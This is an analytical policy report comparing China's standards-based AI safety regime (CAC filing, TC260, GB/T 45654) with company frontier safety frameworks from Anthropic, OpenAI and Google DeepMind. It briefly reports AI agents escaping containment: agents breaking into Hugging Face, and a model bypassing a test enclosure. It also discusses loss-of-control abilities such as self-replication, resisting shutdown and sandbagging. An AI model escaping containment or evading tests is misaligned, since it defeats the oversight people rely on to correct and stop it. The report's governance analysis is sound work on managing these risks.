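# State-written standards and company-written frameworks for governing frontier AI risk

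## The two models and the bodies behind them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text, produce software, answer scientific questions and operate computers. In China, the internet regulator and a national standards committee set most of the safety duties for developers. In the United States and Europe, the main safety rules began as policies that developers wrote for themselves, and legislators have since made parts of them law. This report compares how well each arrangement handles catastrophic risk.

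### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI", a description that covers different models every few months. A regulator needs criteria it can measure. Two Chinese ministries proposed some in October 2026, in draft export controls on AI. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a model would count as frontier if it had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or if it ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard. The draft is not in force and would govern exports, not safety testing, but any rule for "frontier" models needs a measurable cutoff of this kind.

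Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, set the threshold for catastrophic risk at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They point out that this fits both the top tier of China's natural-disaster relief plan and the definition in California's AI safety law. So China and California largely agree on what counts as a catastrophe. The rules discussed here mostly deal with three ways AI could cause one.

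- **Weapons uplift** is the help a model gives to people who could not otherwise build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help for novices. That is weaker than showing that the models do help, and nobody knows how far the practical difficulty of laboratory work still protects us.
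- **Large cyberattacks** could disable infrastructure on which many people depend. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. Defenders use the same tools, and the balance between the two is unclear.
- **Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

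The evidence on loss of control has changed quickly. Bengio and colleagues, using material published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. In September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* described two later incidents: OpenAI agents had escaped and broken into the model repository Hugging Face in July, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed a test enclosure at the UK AI Security Institute. Neither incident put a system permanently beyond human reach, but both were failures of containment, which most of the proposed rules rely on.

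### Laws, regulations, standards and company policies

A legislature passes laws, and the executive issues regulations under powers that a law or constitution gives it. A standard is a technical document that sets out how to test or build something, or what result to reach. In most countries, a standard is not binding until a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. A firm writes its own company policy and can change it at any time, unless something outside the firm prevents it from doing so.

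China's system has more rungs than that, and the differences between them decide what a regulator can demand of a developer.

| Instrument | Who issues it in China | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Binding |
| Departmental rule, often under the title "measures" | A ministry or regulator, alone or with others | Binding, within limits that higher law sets |
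| Mandatory national standard (GB) | A ministry organises the drafting; the State Council approves the text or delegates approval | Binding |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards administration | Voluntary unless another instrument gives it force |
| Enterprise standard | The company itself | The company must meet what it has publicly declared |

The upper rungs come from the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) and the Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2020). Only a law can create a crime, so a regulator's own rule cannot make it a crime to train a model recklessly. Under the *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017), a department also may not add to anyone's duties without a basis in a law or an act of the State Council. China does not yet have a general AI law, so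 AI rules rest on older statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law, which gained language on AI risk monitoring and assessment in October 2025. This may change. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese news report, says that an official of China's planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the agency was speeding up legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI model.

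The lower levels come from the Standardization Law, whose current text took effect in January 2018. In "GB/T", GB abbreviates the Chinese for "national standard" and T stands for "recommended". Nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, according to SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), a translation by a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Ministries can propose mandatory standards only for certain purposes, including human health, the safety of life and property, and national security. Catastrophic AI risk fits under any of these. Under the law, the state only encourages the use of recommended standards.

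In practice, "recommended" standards often carry more weight than the name suggests. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes national standards as generally non-mandatory but a good reference point for companies that have to work out what a vague legal duty requires. The main example in AI is GB/T 45654-2025, which covers 31 categories of risk in generative AI services. It gives detail to duties that are binding because of a separate procedure called filing, in which the provider of a public generative AI service must submit a safety assessment to the regulator and have it accepted before launch.

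Chinese law already provides for rules that companies write, as the last row of the table shows. A firm may draw up its own enterprise standard, must disclose that standard if it uses it, and faces civil liability if its products or services fall short of it. The law is meant for ordinary technical requirements, and it is unclear whether a promise to hold back a dangerous model would count as one.

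### The Chinese bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI services. It writes most of the rules on cybersecurity and data protection, though several authorities with overlapping powers enforce them. In 2023 the CAC and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, the departmental rule on which filing is based.

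Another branch of government handles standards. Zhu's *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (2024) explains that the Standardization Administration of China sits under the State Administration for Market Regulation and sets up technical committees by subject. One of them, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), drafts most of China's AI safety standards. It dates from 2002, and SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that it had published over 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security by April 2026.

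TC260 is formally a committee of the Standardization Administration, and its secretariat sits in an institute of the industry ministry. SESEC (2024) lists the Standardization Administration, the industry ministry and the CAC together as its leadership. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place it under the CAC. That is formally incorrect but a fair guide to where the influence lies, because the agenda of the committee's spring meeting, published by SESEC (2026), lists Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, as chairman. A senior official of the body that judges AI services therefore chairs the committee that drafts the standards for them.

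The fourth body, CNCERT, is the national computer emergency response centre, a technical organisation that Sheehan and Singer also place under the CAC. CNCERT and TC260 publish the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding national document on AI risks and countermeasures. The first version appeared in September 2024 and the second a year later. The Framework contains some of the plainest official Chinese language on catastrophic risk. It covers the risks that terrorists might get weapons knowledge from AI systems and that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power.

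None of that language binds developers. Sheehan and Singer read control of politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and Zhang and colleagues find that existing measures aim mostly at content and security harms and much less at preventing catastrophe. The Chinese state does not, at least yet, dictate strict rules on bioweapons and runaway AI. The CAC has proposed a mandatory standard for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The draft covers human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown. Once TC260 finishes it, the standard would address part of the concern about controlling AI with binding requirements.

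### Company safety frameworks

A company safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when it finds them. Such frameworks date from 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI followed with a first Preparedness Framework in December. Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called the capability threshold. For example, a developer might commit to tighten the security around a model's parameters once tests show that the model could give a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. In the pure form of this arrangement, the company chooses the threshold, designs the test, runs it and decides whether the model has passed.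 Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and describe most such risk management as still voluntary.

### Who writes the rules and who judges

It is tempting to sum all this up as command in China and self-regulation in the West. Both halves need correcting.

Chinese companies help write the state's standards. Before the 2017 reform of the Standardization Law, the government held most of the power to set standards. The revised law encourages companies to take part and assigns the drafting to committees of "relevant stakeholders". Zhu found that research institutes and private enterprises had drafted all the national AI standards he examined, and he calls the system "state-guided but enterprise-led". TC260's new working group on AI security has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. China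 Mobile, a telecoms company, leads the drafting of the mandatory agent standard.

How much independence does this show? Less than Zhu's phrase suggests, I would argue on the evidence he himself gives.

His list of private enterprises on the state's "national AI team" includes China Mobile, which the state owns. A list of drafters also cannot show who won the arguments. In the case Zhu examines most closely, the main security risks in the generative AI standard came directly from the Interim Measures, with violation of "core socialist values" at the top. The companies worked out the technical details of aims that regulators had already set. The agent standard is following a similar course. Some participants object that the definition of an agent is unclear and that binding rules may come too early, but the CAC proposed making the standard mandatory.

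China also has voluntary texts that look much like Western frameworks. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs TC260's working group on AI security, so these ideas could move quickly into state standards if regulators wanted them there.

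The summary's account of the West is out of date. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, will require much the same. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable models, who can show that they comply by following the 2025 Code of Practice, which calls for a safety framework.

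The remaining difference between the two models is who writes the content and who judges it. In China, state bodies set the aims and issue the text, companies supply much of the technical wording, and the CAC decides before launch whether the assessment of a public-facing service is good enough. Under the American state laws, the legislature requires a framework and decides which subjects it must cover. The company then chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and is the first to judge its own model. The European code is in between, prescribing more of the framework's structure but letting the developer define the risk tiers. A Chinese standard can therefore impose strict requirements that address the wrong risks, while a Western law can hold a company to commitments that are too weak to begin with.

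Anyone who designs such a system, or has to judge one, faces these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What makes the rule binding? For a Chinese standard this depends on the procedures that regulators attach to it. For a company framework it depends on how the company can revise the text, and on what a law adds.
2. Should the duty prescribe a particular test or safeguard, set a result to reach, or require the developer to have a plan?
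3. Which developers, models and activities does it cover, and does it reach models that a company uses only internally?
4. Who updates the rule as AI capabilities grow, and how fast can they do it?
5. How can someone outside the company find out whether it complied?
6. What happens when a developer breaks the rule, or when a model causes harm anyway?
7. Who has the right to write the rules, given that the people who know most about the models also profit from them?
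8. Can a state mandate and a company framework work together, and which parts should each supply?

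## Making a Chinese standard binding

A recommended standard becomes binding when a regulator uses it to decide whether to grant something a company needs. For a Chinese chatbot, that is the CAC's acceptance of its filing. The rule that requires the filing contains no test for accepting it. TC260 later wrote the test in documents that are not binding by themselves, and officials apply it to filings.

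### A duty without a pass mark

The duty comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 4, generative AI services must respect the "Core Socialist Values", equal treatment, intellectual property, fair competition and other people's rights. They must also avoid banned content, such as incitement to subversion, and meet requirements for transparency and accuracy. Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms.

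The Measures do not specify how a provider passes. Article 4 requires "effective measures" against discrimination, but no article sets a maximum rate of discriminatory answers. Article 17 refers to "relevant state provisions" without identifying them. The Measures also set no deadline for a decision and list no grounds for refusal. Article 16 requires the ministries to write further rules or guidelines for different types and grades of service, which left room for someone else to supply the detail.

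The CAC first proposed a stricter rule. Article 6 of the April 2023 draft would have required providers to apply to the CAC for an assessment before offering generative AI to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text limits the duty to services that can sway public opinion and requires providers to "carry out" the assessment themselves. The Library of Congress still summarises Article 17 as a duty to apply to the CAC, which is a loose reading of the text but a fair description of what happens in practice.

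The filing requirement is older than the chatbots. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules, traces it to provisions on recommendation algorithms from March 2022. A rule of January 2023 on "deep synthesis", which covers synthetic text, voices and images, put the same duty on deep synthesis services and the firms that supply their technology. In ordinary Chinese administrative usage, filing puts information on record and is weaker than a permit, which Article 23 of the Interim Measures covers separately. Article 17 does not expressly empower officials to reject a filing. Yet Zhang and colleagues describe the assessment as one that providers must pass, and in practice acceptance by the CAC, the most powerful step in the system, works much like a licence.

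### How TC260 supplied the test

On 29 February 2024, six and a half months after the Measures took effect, TC260 gave providers a finished test, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually cited as TC260-003. It is a "technical document", one step below a national standard, which the committee released under its own name. Under its fourth section, providers who file "should conduct safety assessments in accordance with the requirements in Chapter 9" and submit the reports. Under its opening section, the regulator can also use it as "a reference for judging the safety levels of generative AI services", so companies preparing filings and officials reviewing them could work from the same document.

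TC260 then developed the document into a national standard. A draft appeared in May 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It is better known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025. Its introduction repeats Article 17's language on public opinion and social mobilisation, and adds that the standard "supports the conduct of work in areas such as filing and registration management". Regulators may again use it as a reference, and so may third-party evaluators.

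The standard lists 31 risks. Its drafters turned each paragraph of Article 4 of the Measures into a heading, and under it they put risks that a tester can look for.

| Paragraph of Article 4 | Heading in the standard | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values and prohibited content | Content that violates the core socialist values | 8 |
| Discrimination | Discriminatory content | 9 |
| Intellectual property, business ethics, fair competition | Commercial violations | 5 |
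| Other people's lawful rights | Violations of the rights and interests of others | 7 |
| Transparency, accuracy, reliability | Failure to meet the needs of specific service types | 2 |

The standard attaches test questions and numerical pass marks to these risks, which is what Article 4 lacked.

Promotion to a national standard made the test more binding in rank, but hardly in wording. As a recommended standard it is still voluntary, and the word "shall", used throughout, only marks what someone must do to conform. The stated link with filing became looser. TC260-003 contained an instruction to assess under Chapter 9 and submit a report, while the introduction to the national standard has a general phrase about support. The assessment methods, which used to be a chapter of requirements, are now an appendix "for reference".

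The arrangement depends on officials using the standard. No article of the Measures requires the CAC to judge a filing by GB/T 45654. But a CAC official chairs TC260, so it would be odd for the CAC's reviewers to use a different standard.

Companies also need to be able to read a standard to follow it. GB/T 45654 went online on 30 June 2025, two months after China issued it. China also issued two companion standards in April, one on data annotation (people labelling training examples) and one on training data. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy texts, had found no public full text of either by 19 December. Firms that sat in on the drafting presumably knew what the standards would require, but other firms had to work from the 2024 drafts.

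### One chatbot's way through filing

Suppose a start-up in Beijing has trained its own model and wants to release a chatbot called Lantern. *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), distinguishes two procedures that could apply. Because Lantern runs on the start-up's own model, it needs a full filing with the national CAC. If Lantern instead called another company's filed model through an API (a connection by which one program uses another), the start-up would register it with the local internet office, a lighter procedure because the underlying model has already been reviewed.

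The start-up prepares the assessment itself. Zhang and colleagues describe two parts. In the first, the company assembles documents to show that its training data were compliant, that annotators followed proper rules and that it has a plan for monitoring the service after launch. In the second, it has to show through tests that the model does not pose any of the 31 risks.

Under the reference methods in GB/T 45654, an assessor samples the records on data sources, interviews the person in charge of intellectual property, and types test questions into the service. Each item has a list of expected results and counts as non-compliant if any of them is missing. The start-up also has to build its own keyword library and banks of test questions, including questions that Lantern must refuse and others that it must not refuse. The questions it must not refuse cover China's political system, beliefs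 and history, so a model that declines to discuss these subjects also fails.

Lantern first submits its papers to the internet office in Beijing. Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), a notice on a city news site, gives a telephone number for filing enquiries and acceptance. Only the national CAC can complete the filing. Neither the Measures nor the CAC's notice sets out how the two offices divide the review.

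The Measures set almost no rules for **the regulator's own tests**. Under Article 19, the start-up must cooperate with inspections, explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, and give officials technical help and data. Officials could put their own questions to the chatbot, since the standard describes this kind of test, but no article specifies what they ask or how many wrong answers they will tolerate. They must also keep the trade secrets they learn confidential, so an outsider has little chance of working out why Lantern passed.

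The Measures set no time limit for accepting a service, and the CAC's notice gives no waiting times. For a company in a fast-moving market, the wait may matter as much as the pass mark, because a service that is ready in March but not accepted until September loses six months to competitors.

If the CAC does not accept the filing, the start-up cannot lawfully open Lantern to the public. It can still work with the model in-house, because the Measures apply only to public services. They do not prevent it from retraining the model and filing again. They also do not require the CAC to give reasons for a refusal, and they set out no appeal procedure of their own. A company that launches anyway risks penalties that can include suspension of the service.

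After its filing is accepted, Lantern must show its model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on its product page. GB/T 45654 requires an in-house reassessment after an important model update, and Article 17 provides for changes to a filing. The CAC recorded one such change in September and October 2026, among more than a thousand filed services. Developers update their models far more often than that, so the regulator probably doesn't review most models again after an update. This is a serious gap for catastrophic risk, because an update can introduce a dangerous ability as easily as a launch can.

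By 31 October 2026, the CAC had counted 1,245 filed services, and local offices had registered another 955 applications. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) give earlier figures.

| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
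| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

That makes 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Beijing accounts for about a quarter of the total. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) warns against reading the figures as a count of models or companies, since the CAC counts services. The figures also do not show how strict the review is, because the notices list only the services that passed, and nobody can calculate a refusal rate without the number of applications.

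Although the standard is formally only a recommendation, it is the working test in a procedure that over a thousand services have gone through.

### Other ways to make a standard bind

Filing is the route that matters most for chatbots, but Chinese regulators have others.

The most direct way to make a standard binding is to issue it as mandatory, as Chinese regulators did for labels on AI-generated content. Article 12 of the Interim Measures already required providers to label images and videos under the deep synthesis rule. In 2025 the CAC and other departments issued separate Labelling Measures, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The standard covers both visible labels and labels in a file's metadata. Both texts took effect on 1 September 2025. Because the standard is mandatory, the duty to label does not depend on an official's view of a filing, and it lasts as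 long as the service runs.

The two routes also overlap. GB/T 45654 requires the labels on generated images and videos to meet "relevant national regulations and the requirements of standards documents". Lantern's developer therefore faces the labelling duty twice, as binding law and as an item in the filing assessment. Regulators enforce the duty. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits and Tree, reported in February that internet regulators were cracking down on false information that carried no AI label.

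Labels got a mandatory standard and the safety test did not, probably because labels are easier to check. Two inspectors will usually agree on whether a label is present, but whether an answer harms the "national image", one of the 31 risks, is a matter of judgement. A mandatory standard on such questions would limit the discretion officials now have, as well as binding companies. The mandatory standard for AI agents that TC260 is drafting will be harder to check than labelling, because human intervention and emergency shutdown can be documented but fail in use.

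A regulation can also make a recommended standard binding by citing it. The Interim Measures cite no standard, although TC260-003 says that it supports the Measures. Adding an article that names GB/T 45654 would make that standard binding, but the drafters would have to choose between a dated and an undated reference. GB/T 45654 explains in its clause on other standards that a dated reference means only that edition, while an undated one means the latest edition with all amendments. A dated reference would freeze the test while models improve. An undated one would let TC260 change what the law requires each time it revised the text, although a Chinese ministry may not add duties without a basis in higher law.

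Purchasing contracts can also make a standard binding. A state-owned bank that buys a chatbot can write GB/T 45654 into the contract, which then binds the supplier. The Chinese state has great influence as a customer. Zhang and colleagues recount that in early 2026 central regulators moved quickly to restrict OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of concerns about data security. That restriction on use wasn't based on a standard, but it shows how fast the state can close a large market to a product. TC260-003 created similar commercial pressure on model developers. It required a provider building on another company's foundation model (a general model that others adapt) to choose one that had been filed, so a developer that wanted business customers had a commercial reason to file even before the regulator contacted it.

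The government also promotes standards through targets that create expectations but no legal duty. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the industry ministry (MIIT) issued with the CAC and two other bodies, set a target of more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying AI standards by 2026.

The last route is through enforcement and the courts. An inspector deciding whether a provider took "effective measures" can look up what the standard recommends, and a judge in a damages case can treat the standard as evidence of normal care. In its July issue, the Merits and Tree digest reported that the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, but it is not clear from these totals how many cases depended on a standard. This is the least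 predictable way to make a standard binding, because a judge or inspector who relies on a recommended standard in one case can depart from it in the next.

### Where the force runs out

An official standard remains advice if no regulator assesses companies against it. The AI Safety Governance Framework is the clearest example. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of the 2025 version, describes the first edition as a governance "toolbox". The second edition has more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life, including ways to return to an earlier version of a model. A developer who ignores all of them can still file a chatbot if it passes the content tests. TC260's emergency response guidelines for generative AI are also advice. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, they set out four levels of severity and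 ten categories of incident, but no step at which a regulator withholds anything from a company that has not prepared.

In a paragraph on catastrophic risk, TC260-003 asked providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to consider the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The paragraph was in the same section as the instruction on filing. But the chapter on assessment covered only training data, generated content and refusals, so a provider could comply with the paragraph by paying attention to these dangers, without testing for them. The national standard has no such section, and its list of 31 risks includes neither weapons uplift nor loss of control. Zhang and colleagues treat the paragraph as a precedent on which TC260 could build, but it is a rather discouraging one,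 since it was dropped when the text became a national standard.

Because the Measures contain no pass mark, the CAC can hold back a service that meets every numerical requirement in GB/T 45654, or approve one that does not. Developers have reason to dislike that discretion, but it also gives reviewers room to test for serious risks. Article 4 already forbids services from endangering national security or people's physical well-being, so reviewers could probably test Lantern for help with pathogens under the existing text. Outsiders cannot see whether reviewers do this, and it is hard for them to rely on a safeguard that depends on reviewers' private judgement.

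Accounts of the process differ. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Zeng, Liang and Zhang that describes Chinese AI governance as moving from "soft law first" to coordinating soft and hard law, and they suggest that this shift may explain how TC260's non-binding texts eventually become mandatory standards. Similarly, Geopolitechs argues that after the generative AI rules, the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding law and kept its influence through TC260. That judgement is now slightly dated, because a binding rule on human-like AI companions took effect in July 2026. The first such service appeared in the filing figures that autumn.

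The safety test is a poor example of soft standards hardening into law. The binding duty came first, in August 2023, and the non-binding text specifying how to meet it came later. That content has since risen in rank to GB/T 45654, but this is still a recommended standard, not hard law. TC260-003 gained its force because an existing procedure needed a test. No comparable procedure exists for dangerous capabilities, and another edition of the Governance Framework will not create one, so there is little reason to expect the Framework to harden by itself.

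CSET raises a more basic doubt about whether companies will follow these standards at all. In the introduction to its 2026 translation of GB/T 45654, it says it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given fierce competition and rapid model changes in the Chinese industry. This worry is more convincing for some clauses than for others. An official can check a chatbot's answers by questioning it. It is much harder to establish afterwards whether a company sampled every data source before collecting the data, and companies in a hurry know this. The standard is therefore likely to constrain what a model says in public more than how the company built it.

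One remedy would be to put the duty in a statute. Zhang and colleagues argue that a national AI law could give emergency preparedness a stronger foundation than standards alone, and they cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that calls for a consolidated law for clarity. A statute could expressly empower the regulator to refuse a filing, require reasons and list dangerous capabilities among the things a provider must test. TC260 would almost certainly still have to write the tests.

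## Writing and revising a company safety framework

Company safety frameworks cover the catastrophic dangers that the Chinese filing test leaves out. How much protection they give depends on how a company writes its framework and how easily the company can change it.

### The Seoul promises

Anthropic developed its 2023 policy with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Zhang and colleagues, the researcher Holden Karnofsky gave such policies their general if-then form. He argued that people who disagree about how near catastrophic risks are can still agree on what to do if a particular ability appears. He also thought voluntary policies could serve as prototypes for regulation.

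Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which followed an international AI summit. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and three Chinese developers: Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Among other things, each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
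- explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold
- neither develop nor deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds
- publish a safety framework

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated comparison, also lists twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

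The published frameworks vary in how much they commit companies to. METR found that all twelve included a policy for updating the framework, but only eight gave conditions for halting a model's development, although that was the most demanding promise made in Seoul.

Chinese companies have made separate pledges with state backing. In December 2024, seventeen signed the AI Safety Commitments of the state-backed AI Industry Alliance, promising to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix the risks they found. A revised version, from the World AI Conference in July 2025, added a pledge to assess abuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but none of the pledges they quote sets a level of ability at which a company must hold a model back. Concordia AI found that only three of the thirteen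 Chinese developers it surveyed had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities but did not release the results.

### Choosing the dangers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) show how developers write and revise safety frameworks.

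| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
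| Levels | Two thresholds for weapons, one for each other danger | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical |
| Response at the top level | A strong argument that the risk is contained, which is binding only in some competitive situations | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Safeguards and a safety case before external release and, for automated research, before high-risk internal use |

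A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. A model's ability must plausibly lead to the harm, the ability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it as easily with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no practical remedy.

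OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is far higher than those in California's law and China's disaster plan, so an attack could count as a catastrophe for a government but not as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic sets no figure and reserves "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

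OpenAI puts a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources in a lower tier called "Research Categories", along with sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. These abilities are central to loss of control, but they get less definite rules because OpenAI requires a danger to be measurable and does not yet know how to test for them well.

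The companies also disagree about which risks belong on the list. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI restricts political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, a strange gap in a year when AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Setting the thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar lower thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, both concerning real help for people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of weapon. The higher thresholds concern new weapons. A model would cross Anthropic's if it let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. It would reach OpenAI's Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full engineering of a biological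 threat without human intervention.

If a company compared each new model only with the previous one, every increase in danger could look small while the total grew. OpenAI instead compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline.

Thresholds for automated AI research are harder to write. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple in a year, so effective scale grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the speed, two years of progress happen in one, and effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

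OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so it would probably be reached before OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, although the two companies measure progress differently.

Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February. In July it decided that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they merely offset a slowdown in progress from other causes. It admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

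### From a test result to a safeguard

Google DeepMind describes the sequence of steps most fully:

1. Staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm and define the minimum abilities it would need. This is the Critical Capability Level.
2. They run "early warning evaluations" and set an alert threshold, which is meant to flag a model before it reaches the critical level.
3. If a model sets off the alert, they analyse how close it is and draw up a response plan, which usually means safeguards.
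4. They assess the risk that remains and decide whether it is acceptable.

The company has discretion at each step. If staff judge that a model is still far from the critical level, their response to an alert may include changing the alert threshold. A later version of a model gets a new full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities that could materially undermine the earlier case for safety. This spares staff from repeating tests after every small update, but they must notice which updates matter.

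The safeguards are either security measures, which prevent theft of the model's parameters (weights), or deployment measures, which limit what users or the model itself can do. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk, the April update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it must stop further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. This rule became relevant when Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026. But OpenAI itself decides whether safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, argues that the 2025 version has a more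 sensible structure than its predecessor but is not much of a commitment, because it mostly leaves out how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

### Who decides, and what the public sees

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who run such a process matter as much as its formal structure. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

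At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' behaviour, the board and the trust must both approve it. This extra check is well placed because a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to believe that its rivals are worse.

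Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whereas a system card accompanies a particular model. Anthropic can remove sensitive details from the report, but it must disclose each redaction and show the full text to at least 200 employees. Anthropic and OpenAI address some legal requirements in separate documents, and OpenAI (2026) published one in May for California's law and the EU code.

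### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

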